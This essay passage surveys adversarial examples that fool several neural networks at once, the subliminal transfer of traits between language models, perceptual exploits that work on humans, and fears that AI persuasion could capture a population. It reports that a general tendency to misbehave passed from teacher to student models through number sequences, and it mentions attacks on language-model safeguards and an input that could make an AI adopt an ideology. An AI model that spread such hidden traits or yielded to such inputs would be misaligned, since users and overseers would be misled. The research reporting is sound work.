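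Another commenter tried to escape the circle by defining rationality as reliability. A mind would count as sufficiently rational if it tends to reach true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. An examiner could set it thousands of problems in arithmetic, navigation and medicine and count the correct answers without mentioning the argument in dispute. The examiner would then discover, rather than assume by definition, that minds which use modus ponens do well.

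The definition is an improvement, but a grey man can still pass the exam. Suppose the examiner sets 10,000 problems and the grey man's blind spot makes him miss one. If the pass mark is 99.99% or lower, he passes and still rejects the argument. If the examiner demands a perfect score and includes the disputed conclusion among the problems, every mind that passes accepts the conclusion, but only because accepting it is a condition of passing. If she leaves the conclusion out, even a perfect score doesn't show that a mind would accept it. Reliability therefore supports the more modest claim that minds that do well on many problems will probably accept a good argument about a similar one.

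Extending this to morality is difficult because the examiner needs to know the correct answers. If an engineer miscalculates the load on a bridge, the bridge may collapse. Moral answers have no equally clear check, so the examiner would have to mark them by her own moral views, which are part of what is in dispute.

One commenter proposed survival as a test of reasoning. A mind that reasons "I don't want to die, this poison will kill me, so I should drink it" will soon die. The test favours minds that choose effective means to their ends, but it does much less to favour one set of ends over another, so a careful murderer could pass it. Bad reasoning can even help a mind survive. The novelist Upton Sinclair observed that a man has trouble understanding something when his job depends on his not understanding it.

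### The age of the Earth

Some readers took Yudkowsky to have refuted the idea that morality is objective. Chris Hallquist, another writer on the same forum, replied in 2013 that the reasoning applies just as well to mathematics and science. Some possible minds reject modus ponens, like Carroll's Tortoise. Others expect every pattern to fail. If asked why they keep reasoning in a way that has never worked, they would answer that its past failures are why they expect it to work next time.

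Hallquist also considered people who believe that God created the Earth a few thousand years ago. Perhaps evidence could persuade every actual person who believes this, but there could certainly be a mind that no evidence would persuade. The Earth's age doesn't depend on whether such a mind is possible.

Hallquist was attacking the argument that moral questions have no objective answers because no argument about morality would persuade every possible mind. This assumes that if a question has an objective answer, some argument for that answer would persuade every possible mind. The same reasoning would show that the question of the Earth's age has no objective answer, so anyone who thinks it has one has to reject the assumption. Yudkowsky also rejects it, and concludes that what makes a belief valid or rational can't be an argument that every possible mind would accept.

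Hallquist's comparison removes one objection to objective morality without giving any reason to believe in it. One commenter thought it also hid an important difference. Any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind would probably accept something close to relativity, but a mind that wanted only to make paperclips could understand physics perfectly and still not value life or beauty.

The difference is real, and defining rationality as reliability helps make it precise. A mind that rejected most of physics would do badly on a broad exam, while the paperclip-maker might get full marks. A moral realist can answer that the paperclip-maker may not disagree with anybody, since, like the amoralist, it might believe that killing is wrong and not care.

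### What survives on each reading

On the causal reading, Yudkowsky is right that for every argument, whether in ethics, physics or arithmetic, some physically possible mind would hear it and not assent. The only serious way to resist this is to deny that a system with a single blind spot is a mind, and that would probably exclude most humans. His construction does not show how common such minds are, or whether evolution or engineers would ever produce one.

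Neither the counting argument nor the construction argument refutes the rational reading, because a mind that withholds assent may be breaking a norm that binds it. A mind that understands Euclid's proof and still rejects the theorem plausibly does so. Showing the same for moral arguments requires premises that no agent could reasonably give up, or an account of rational commitment that doesn't assume the conclusion. Kantians have proposed both, but none of their proposals has won general acceptance.

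These results give little reason to expect that anyone in an actual population would resist a given argument. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind rejects an argument because someone has built it differently from a mind that accepts it. If the members of a population share a design, they may all lack the feature that would lead one of them to reject the argument.

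## Inputs that fool many neural networks at once, found since 2013

Identical copies of a computer program share their whole design, so an input that fools one copy fools them all. More surprisingly, neural networks with different starting values, training data and even designs often make mistakes on the same inputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Most of the evidence about shared mistakes comes from image classifiers, which are networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list.

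### The first adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier mislabel it. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. They changed pictures of several different things so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, a leading classifier of photographs at the time, labelled them all as ostriches.

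Random noise fools classifiers far less effectively than adversarial changes do. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still identified about half correctly. An adversarial change about a sixteenth of that size made a classifier misidentify every digit.

A change designed to make one neural network misread a picture can also fool a network trained on different pictures. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 pictures of digits into two halves and trained a separate network of the same design on each. The smallest changes that fooled the first network fooled the second on only 5.9% of digits. When they enlarged the changes, the figure rose to 43%, while random noise of the same size caused errors on 2.7%. Enlarged changes designed for the second network fooled the first on 27%.

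### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to the weighted sums themselves. Suppose that a unit multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most effective choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, which shifts the total by

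ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, and each input changes by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, in whichever direction raises the weighted total. The total then rises by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. That is enough, under the standard formula for turning totals into probabilities, to take a classifier from 95% sure that a picture doesn't show a cat to 95% sure that it does. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.015 if all the weights were the same size.

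Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether slightly raising each input value would increase or decrease a network's error, then shifted every value a tiny amount in the direction that increased the error. In their best-known example, this made the network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. They argued that the method works because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

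On this account, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and an attacker only has to change an input in roughly the right direction. Networks that learn the same task also end up with similar weights, so a change that aligns with one network's weights will tend to align with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea by giving digits that fooled a deep network to two simpler classifiers. When these classifiers also made a mistake, the nearly linear one gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the much less linear one did so 54.3% of the time. The less linear classifier also had very low confidence in its wrong answers, though classifiers like it learn poorly in other respects.

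They also trained twelve networks that differed only in their random choices during training and combined their answers. The combined answer was wrong for 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve networks and 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one, so adding the other eleven gave little protection.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks don't behave linearly between a picture and its adversarial version, although the linear account assumes they do, and that their response bends more in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The sum above is still correct for a single unit, but it can't be the whole explanation for a deep network.

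### One pattern for most pictures

A single pattern might cause one network to misclassify most pictures, or a single altered picture might fool many networks. The fear that one argument could persuade everybody corresponds to the second case.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found patterns of the first kind and tested whether they also worked on other networks. To build each pattern, they went through 10,000 pictures one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change the label the network gave a picture, they added the smallest extra change that would do so, then trimmed the pattern to keep it faint. They tested the result on 50,000 new pictures.

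| Network the pattern was made for | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The patterns made for VGG-16 and VGG-19, two sizes of one design, worked better on the other VGG network than on any unrelated one. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues that also found that adversarial examples transfer better between similar designs.

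These rates are for one network at a time. The pattern for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on every network, but it can have fooled all six at once on at most 53.6% of pictures, and the true share may be much lower. Further training on pictures containing such patterns gave limited protection. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F this way, a new pattern still changed 76.2% of its labels.

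### Explanations of transfer

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, explained transfer by comparing networks' decision boundaries, where a small further change to an input would change a network's label. If two networks have nearly the same boundary, a change that pushes an input well past one probably pushes it past the other. On average, an adversarial change had to cover a distance of 1.64 to reach the boundary of a network that classified digits, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 further or nearer. The attacks covered a distance of 5, more than enough to cross both. Training the second network on adversarial examples widened the gap to 0.63, which was still far too small to stop the attacks.

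They also counted how many directions, all at right angles to one another, an attacker could use. For one pair of networks, they found about 44 directions that fooled the first, of which about 25 also fooled the second. A random mixture of the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type then standard for images, only about 2 of 15 directions fooled both.

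Close boundaries explain how an error can pass between networks, but not why separately trained networks learn such close boundaries. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the reason is in the pictures. Photographs of cats may contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help distinguish cats from other animals. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones without visibly changing the picture.

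The researchers tested this by training a new network only on pictures whose labels looked wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an existing network labelled it "cat", then file it under "cat". They tested the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs of ten kinds of object. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. It should have learned nothing useful if the adversarial changes were meaningless glitches. In a harder version, every dog might go under "cat" and every cat under "ship", so that the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on those pictures still got 43.7% right.

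They also used this to test their explanation of transfer. They trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool one particular network. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if transfer depends on networks using the same faint patterns.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network that labels an altered photograph of a dog as a cat is responding to a pattern that is good evidence of a cat in ordinary photographs. That makes the error a little more like being misled by forged evidence than like being hypnotised. But the method still counts as a shared exploit under the test of keeping the method and changing the claim, because the attacker could use the same procedure to make the network label the dog a frog or a lorry.

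Researchers still dispute the explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned how useful the fragile patterns are, arguing that they help much less when networks learn by other methods. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) holds that some adversarial examples exploit fragile patterns, while others are "bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed adversarial examples that didn't transfer, and found that a new network could learn nothing useful from them. It now seems likely that adversarial examples have more than one cause, and that the ones that depend on patterns in shared data are most likely to transfer.

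### Where transfer fails

Several networks can each be easy to fool even when no single input fools them all. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with two simple classifiers that distinguished threes from sevens. One was linear, and the other could also use products of pairs of pixels. At first, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

The researchers then altered two pixels in the middle of every picture so that they had opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. Neither pixel alone helps identify the digit, so the linear classifier ignored them, but the sign of their product identifies it perfectly, and the other classifier learned to rely on it. An attacker could fool that classifier by flipping the product's sign, which had no effect on the linear one. The linear classifier's adversarial examples stopped working on the other. To fool both, the attacker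 had to make both changes to the same picture, much as a canvasser might need a different argument for each voter.

Causing a particular error is harder than causing just any error. Yanpei Liu and colleagues reported in 2016 that when they altered photographs to make one network give a chosen wrong label, other networks almost never gave that label, even though changes that merely caused some mistake transferred easily. The chosen label transferred much more often when they designed the change against several networks at once. The difference makes sense because any change that moves an image out of its correct class causes a mistake, but only some of those changes produce a particular label, such as "ostrich", and these may differ between networks. Anyone who wanted a whole population to adopt one particular belief would face this harder problem.

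Attacks on the safeguards of language models sometimes transfer too, but in 2024 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported that altered images used to attack models that handle both images and text almost never did. Their follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), offers an explanation based on the difference between changes to the input and changes to a network's representation, the internal values it computes from the input. In their tests on image classifiers, altering the images produced errors that transferred, while altering the internal values fooled the network under attack but had little or no effect on others. Among the internal changes, those to the layer nearest the image transferred best.

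An attack on a network's internal values can depend on how the network stores information, even when another network gives every picture the same score. Suppose one network stores two internal values, *a* and *b*, and computes its score as 3*a* − *b*. A second network stores the same values in the opposite order and has its weights swapped to match, so its scores are identical. Any change to a picture affects both scores equally, but adding 1 to the first stored value raises the first network's score by 3 and lowers the second's by 1.

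### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) restates it as the claim that increasingly capable networks converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in design, training data and medium. If so, a network trained on photographs and one trained on text would come to organise what they represent in the same way.

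Two networks may store their internal values in different orders or on different scales, so researchers compare the relations between inputs rather than the values themselves. One method takes a set of pictures, finds each picture's nearest neighbours in each network's representation, and measures how much the two lists overlap. Other methods compare the overall arrangement of the pictures.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that such scores can be misleading, since larger networks score higher partly by chance. They estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the pictures so that they no longer matched, and corrected for it. After the correction, agreement about nearest neighbours still rose with size, but the rise in overall similarity largely disappeared. They called this more modest conclusion Aristotelian. Shi, Han and colleagues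 (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself may have removed the rise, as Gröger and colleagues had applied it to the highest score across many layers. They concluded that the question of overall convergence remains open.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what they are converging towards. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. On one measure of overall similarity, it found untrained language models more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity comes from their design rather than from training. It also found that trained models are more alike in how they process their input than in how they reason about it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar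 representations wouldn't establish that there is a single underlying reality behind them.

The hypothesis generalizes Davidad's hope that capable minds will discover the same concepts. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim, that capable networks increasingly represent the same things as most alike. Shared sources are a problem too, because developers train most large networks on overlapping collections of human writing and photographs.

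Stronger convergence wouldn't necessarily make networks more vulnerable to the same attacks either. The two networks that store *a* and *b* in opposite orders give the same distance between any two pictures, so by the usual measures they have converged completely. But an attack on the internal values of one would still fail on the other.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025 researchers found a different way for one network to influence another, which they called subliminal learning. In the experiments described in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" language model with a trait such as a fondness for owls wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. A general tendency to misbehave also passed from teacher to student. In their earlier summary,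 *Subliminal Learning*, the researchers reported that this happened only when teacher and student started as the same base model.

They gave a mathematical reason for that limit, shown here in a simplified case. Suppose the teacher is the base model with its weights shifted by a small amount δ. The teacher's answers differ from the base model's by about *J*δ, where *J* records how the answers respond to changes in the weights. A student that starts from the base model and learns to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's answers will shift its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The dot product of this direction with δ is |*J*δ|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights.

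Two papers from 2026 proposed other mechanisms. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that the student learns a direction in its internal activations, which researchers can also add by hand to produce the trait. Directions taken from one model are less useful for predicting another model's output, which would explain why traits pass less easily between different models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights.

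The newest evidence counts against both the strict limit and the shortcut explanation. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transmitted a preference while training all of a student's weights. They also found some transfer between small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design, in every case tested, though it was usually far weaker. When teacher and student were the same model from one family, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a comparison group whose teacher had no preference. The typical increase among these students was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% beat the whole comparison group, typically by less than one point, although one gained 61 points. Between two families with different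 designs, the share was 14% and the typical increase was 2.5 points.

Part of the signal can lie in simple number frequencies. Tang and colleagues measured how often a biased teacher began its sequences with each number, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences transmitted 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

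Subliminal learning is a clear example of influence without argument, because a list of numbers is no reason to prefer owls. But it works by changing the student's weights through training on thousands of examples, so it is more like an upbringing than a speech. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider the traits they tested simplistic and say that more complex ones need further study.

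### From a wrong label to a settled belief

An image classifier has to choose a label from its list. It usually processes a picture once and can't ask for another or reconsider. No network in the classifier experiments examined its own mistake and then endorsed it. A walker who mistakes a tree stump for a dog at dusk makes a comparable error, because she has misperceived something without being persuaded of it. The experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about whether one argument could win the lasting assent of reflective minds.

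The networks are also a narrow sample. People built them from similar parts and trained them in similar ways on similar or identical data, so their shared errors are very weak evidence about all physically possible minds. They are better evidence about AI systems built from a few base models, which may share both their data and their starting weights.

For such a population, the experiments do undermine one source of reassurance. Separately trained systems can make the same mistakes, so they may not catch each other's errors. Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve networks were trained separately and mostly failed together. The two classifiers of threes and sevens were less likely to share errors because they relied on different features of the pictures. Reflection needs the same kind of independence, because a second look that relies on the same misleading features will repeat the first mistake.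 The twelve networks had only the altered pixels, so they could not get independent evidence as the walker can by going closer and touching the stump.

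## Weaknesses that human minds share, and experiments on them since 2018

People all have much the same kind of eyes and brain. An input that exploited something common to all human brains might therefore fool everybody in the same way, and people wouldn't discover the mistake by comparing what they saw. Visual illusions suggest that people do share some weaknesses, and since 2018 researchers have used neural networks to look for new ones.

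### Pictures seen for a fifteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for neural networks also affect people. Nobody can calculate which small change to a picture would most mislead a human brain, because that would require detailed access to its wiring. The researchers instead designed each change to fool ten networks at once, since changes that fool many networks are more likely to fool a new one. They also blurred some of the networks' input roughly as the eye blurs the edges of a scene.

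The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two answers. Each session used pictures of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The changes to the pictures were large enough to notice, at up to 32 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. For comparison, the researchers also showed pictures with the same changes flipped upside down, which disturbed the pictures just as much but had almost no effect on networks.

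On average, people made more mistakes when the changes were upright than when they were upside down. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse with the upright changes, as did 16 of the 24 who sorted spiders and snakes and 23 of the 32 who sorted vegetables. Chance alone would make about half of each group do worse, so the counts show a tendency that may not extend to everybody.

In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the answer that matched the alteration more often than they would have by chance. If the alterations had only made the pictures harder to see, neither wrong answer would have become more likely than the other, so they must have carried some information that human vision uses.

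People with unlimited time generally saw what the pictures showed. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which their networks lacked, may protect people who have time to look. They also said that unhurried human vision might have weaknesses that researchers can't find with such networks.

### Unlimited time to look

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a small effect even without a time limit. For example, they showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat.

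In this experiment with 389 participants, people chose the version that the change favoured on 52% of trials when no colour value had moved by more than 2 steps out of 255. Guessing would give 50%. A network that had played no part in designing the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time. Larger changes affected people more. Two other experiments of similar size, using different comparisons, also found a bias in the predicted direction.

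In a million such choices, a 52% rate would move about 20,000 from one picture to the other. That could matter to an advertiser, but nobody had come to believe that a picture of an omelette showed a cat. People also had almost nothing else to base their choice on. When they had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors.

An earlier dispute shows how easily such experiments can mislead. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people could anticipate the labels that networks gave to strange or altered images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) replied that people were partly making educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When the experiments controlled for this, people's agreement with the networks fell nearly to chance.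 The omelette experiment is less open to that objection, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on whether they were looking for a cat or a truck.

### Pictures made with robust networks

Much stronger effects come from robust networks, which developers have trained on adversarial examples so that small changes no longer fool them easily. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such networks to alter pictures. They showed 119 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose one of nine kinds of animal. With the strongest changes in the main tests, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers picked a target animal in advance, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size designed with an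 ordinary network had hardly any effect.

These changes were clearly visible. Spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 colour values, they would move each by about 20 steps out of 255. A critic could say that the researchers had in effect painted a faint cat over a dog, and that people who reported a cat were seeing what was there. *L-WISE* (2024), a related study, leaves the same doubt. It strengthened the signs of a picture's *true* category to help people learn to recognise that category, but couldn't establish whether this brought out existing features or added new ones.

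Gaziv and colleagues also didn't know which of these weaknesses all humans share and which belong to individuals, because they pooled people's answers and required only two people to judge each picture. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives some evidence on this. It used 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed. The judgments of 60 people agreed with those of four such networks no more often than chance, but were highly predictable from other people's judgments. People therefore seem to share habits of seeing that these networks lack, so a search that relies on the networks could miss weaknesses that come from those habits.

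Neural networks also respond alike to some images that people see as different. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until a network's internal values at a chosen layer matched those it produced for a particular photograph. From that layer on, the network responded to the two images in nearly the same way. In the first experiment, 22 people sorted the generated images into 16 categories. They could recognise images matched at early layers, but many of those matched at late layers looked like noise to them, and they sorted these little better than chance.

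The result was similar for recorded speech. Other networks also mostly failed to recognise the late-layer images, so much of what a network ignores seems peculiar to that network. Feather and colleagues couldn't test whether individual people have such blind spots, because their method requires access to all the internal values. If people do, an input that exploits one person's blind spot might look like nonsense to everyone else.

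### Steering choices with rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried to influence people's choices. They trained a network to imitate 484 people who had played a simple game. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate that network, and used the adversary on new players.

In the game, each player chose between two squares 100 times, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square but controlled when they appeared. Its goal was to make players prefer one square, and the 157 new players chose that square 70% of the time. Simulations suggest it rewarded the favoured square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice.

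The adversary responded to each player's choices, so different players met different sequences of rewards. In this it resembled a canvasser who tailors an argument to each voter more than a single argument given to everyone. In a second game, the adversary couldn't see the player's responses. Players had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, and the adversary controlled only when the rare ones appeared. Players made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The two games are too different for an exact comparison, but the untailored attack added only about two errors per player.

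In a third game, players repeatedly invested money with the adversary. Each investment tripled, and the adversary determined how much the player got back. When trained to earn as much as possible, it learned a confidence trick, repaying generously at first, then keeping more, and returning nothing in the last round.

These tactics depended on how the player learned. In the game with two squares, an adversary trained against a simple learning program made that program choose the favoured square 73.4% of the time, but an adversary trained for humans managed only 55.2% against the same program. People also differ in how much adversarial attacks disrupt their choices. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, reports a correlation of −0.60, across two games of these kinds, between a measure of a person's ordinary pattern of choices and how far the attack disrupted that pattern. The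 measure would account for about 36% of the variation in disruption between people.

### The Pokémon broadcast of 1997

On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television showed red and blue flashes alternating about twelve times a second for several seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers, nearly all of them children, to hospital. Many had suffered seizures.

About 4.6 million households were watching. If each had only one viewer, the 685 casualties amounted to about one viewer in 6,700, and the share was smaller if families watched together. Some 12,000 other children reported milder symptoms. Including them would raise the share to about one in 360, but Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued in 2001 that anxiety and news coverage explained many of the milder cases.

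Flashing lights can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, which affects roughly one person in 4,000 and is more common among the young. Many of the children had never had a seizure before, so neither they nor their parents could have known of the weakness. The flashes acted directly on the nervous system and reached millions of people at once, but almost all of them lacked the weakness. An input can therefore do serious harm across a large population without affecting most of its members.

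### An illusion that may not depend on culture

The Müller-Lyer illusion affects far more people. A line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equally long line whose end-strokes point the other way. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested nearly 1,900 people from 17 societies. Adults in Evanston, Illinois, saw the lines as equal only when the one with arrowheads was about a fifth longer, while San foragers from the Kalahari were barely affected. One explanation was that the illusion depends on upbringing, because people who grow up among square rooms and buildings learn to read such angles as near or distant corners.

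Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone reassessed this evidence in 2025 and concluded that culture does not create the illusion. Guppies and pigeons are susceptible to it, and it occurs even in figures without straight lines. Nine Indian children who had been blind from early life because of cataracts saw it within two days of surgery. Amir and Firestone also found inconsistencies in the old cross-cultural studies.

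Their evidence counts strongly against the theory that square buildings cause the illusion. It is weaker evidence that the illusion is equally strong everywhere, because surroundings could still affect the strength of an illusion they didn't cause. But the illusion now looks like a good example of a weakness that nearly all sighted people share.

### A trap that Go programs miss and people see

Machines can also share a weakness that people easily recognise. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it played Go badly in general and amateurs could beat it.

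The adversary's main trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. The same adversary also won a small percentage of its games against two other superhuman programs, although it had never trained against them. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to beat several top programs without help from a computer.

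Experienced human players can see that the ring is in danger. The programs missed it despite their great strength in ordinary positions, perhaps because they had learned mainly from games against themselves, which may seldom have included such rings. Follow-up work in 2024 found that neither extra training nor a different network design removed the weakness. If humans share a similar blind spot, minds that learned in a different way may be best placed to notice it.

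### Telling an argument from an exploit

Four questions help to distinguish an argument from an exploit. The answers for a familiar illusion are nearly the opposite of those for Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime.

| | Müller-Lyer illusion | Euclid's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the effect depend on content? | No. It depends on how the figure looks, and a description in words doesn't produce it. | Yes. The proof works in Greek, English or braille, but fails if someone changes an essential step. |
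| Does the belief survive an explanation of how the input produced it? | No. The lines still look unequal, but people who understand the illusion stop believing that they are. | Yes. Explaining why the proof convinces people means going through its steps. |
| Does the method work equally well for false conclusions? | Yes. The end-strokes can make either of two equal lines look longer. | No. A similar argument that there *is* a largest prime would contain a mistake. |
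| Does the effect vanish in differently built minds? | Partly. A program that measures the lines is unaffected, but guppies are not. | No, provided that they can follow it. |

None of these questions is decisive alone. If a sufficiently powerful exploit, such as a flickering pattern, made people certain that 91 is prime, some might stay certain even after learning what it had done to them. The Go programs show the limits of the fourth question, because several minds that learned in similar ways can share an error. A mind's rejection of an argument can also mislead, since a mind with a grey man inside would reject Euclid's proof even though the proof is sound. The most useful comparison is with minds that reason well about similar subjects but learned in a different way.

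It is unclear how to classify the adversary that hid rewards behind squares. A player who sees one square yield rewards more often has a reason to choose it, so in that respect she is responding to content. But the adversary could have used the same method to favour either square, and she should stop trusting the pattern once she learns how the adversary places the rewards. This looks more like a lawyer presenting only the true facts that help his client than like an illusion. A good reasoner could fall for it if she had no reason to suspect that someone was selecting what she saw.

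Moral arguments are even harder to test, because people have no agreed way to check which moral conclusions are false. They can't directly tell whether a method of persuasion works equally well for false conclusions, but they can ask whether the same speaker could make the opposite conclusion just as convincing. If he could, their agreement with him is poor evidence that he is right.

The fourth question is harder to answer when an argument relies on sympathy. Vivid facts about a famine might persuade most people to give money but leave the coherent Caligula unmoved. If sympathy is only a feature of how human brains work, the argument looks a little like an exploit that he happens to resist. If suffering gives everyone a reason to help, he is missing a reason that other people can see. Comparing him with other minds can't settle which description is right, because Hume and Kant disagreed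 about that very question.

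## The fear since 2020 that one argument could capture a reflecting population

Since 2020, several writers on humanity's long-term future have worried that an idea could change what nearly everyone believes or values and leave them unwilling to reconsider. Such an idea would do the most harm if it appeared while people were deciding what to do with the rest of history. Adversarial pictures and illusions, by contrast, mostly affect what people report in the moment, and people who doubt what they saw can look again.

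### The long reflection

The Australian philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make its own destruction very unlikely. People could then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire" (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*) before choosing a future, a period Ord called the long reflection. Its supporters think a long delay would be worthwhile because some choices, such as how to use other galaxies, may be impossible to undo. According to *Long reflection*, an online reference entry, Ord suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

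On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked MacAskill whether so much reflection might be dangerous, because if moral progress is a random walk and people have been lucky so far, another thousand years could undo that luck. MacAskill replied that many forces act on what people believe, and that one weak force is what the best arguments support. He said the long reflection is meant to let that force guide people's values before they do anything drastic. A weak force can matter a great deal over time, as it did for the two walkers whose views stayed much closer together after a thousand steps.

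But the walkers could always take another step. Suppose instead that each year a society has a one-in-a-million chance of adopting a bad view that it will never reconsider. The chance that it does so is about 1% over 10,000 years and about 63% over a million. The yearly figure is invented, and people might learn to recognise such views. If they don't, a longer reflection gives people more time to be persuaded by good arguments, but it also makes it more likely that they adopt a bad view and stop reflecting.

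Critics doubt that the long reflection could happen. Felix Stocker asked in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) whether humanity had any way to reach it. He and the economist Robin Hanson objected that making humanity safe would itself require huge, irreversible decisions, such as those about world government and changes to the human mind. Protecting people against dangerous ideas raises the same problem, because before the reflection began, somebody would have to decide who may stop an idea from spreading. That is the kind of question people were supposed to consider during the reflection.

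### Persuasion tools, traps and black holes

In *Persuasion Tools*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) considered how AI might change persuasion. His examples included chatbots trained to persuade people and programs that coach a human persuader through a conversation. He expected these tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, so that people would reason together somewhat worse, but not disastrously. Still, he thought small advantages would matter. If one message spreads 10% faster than a rival in each round of retelling, it will be about 117 times as widespread after 50 rounds.

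Most of Kokotajlo's tools would find a different argument for each person. They could still produce capture, in which enough of a population lastingly adopts one view that the population stops revising it, because different arguments can lead people to the same conclusion. The tool closest to a single irresistible argument was one he called the "Imperius Curse", after the Harry Potter spell. It is an adversarial example that makes its target agree to a request or adopt an entire ideology. He presumed it wouldn't work on humans but thought it might work on AI systems, because an attacker could steal a copy of one and try inputs on it until something worked.

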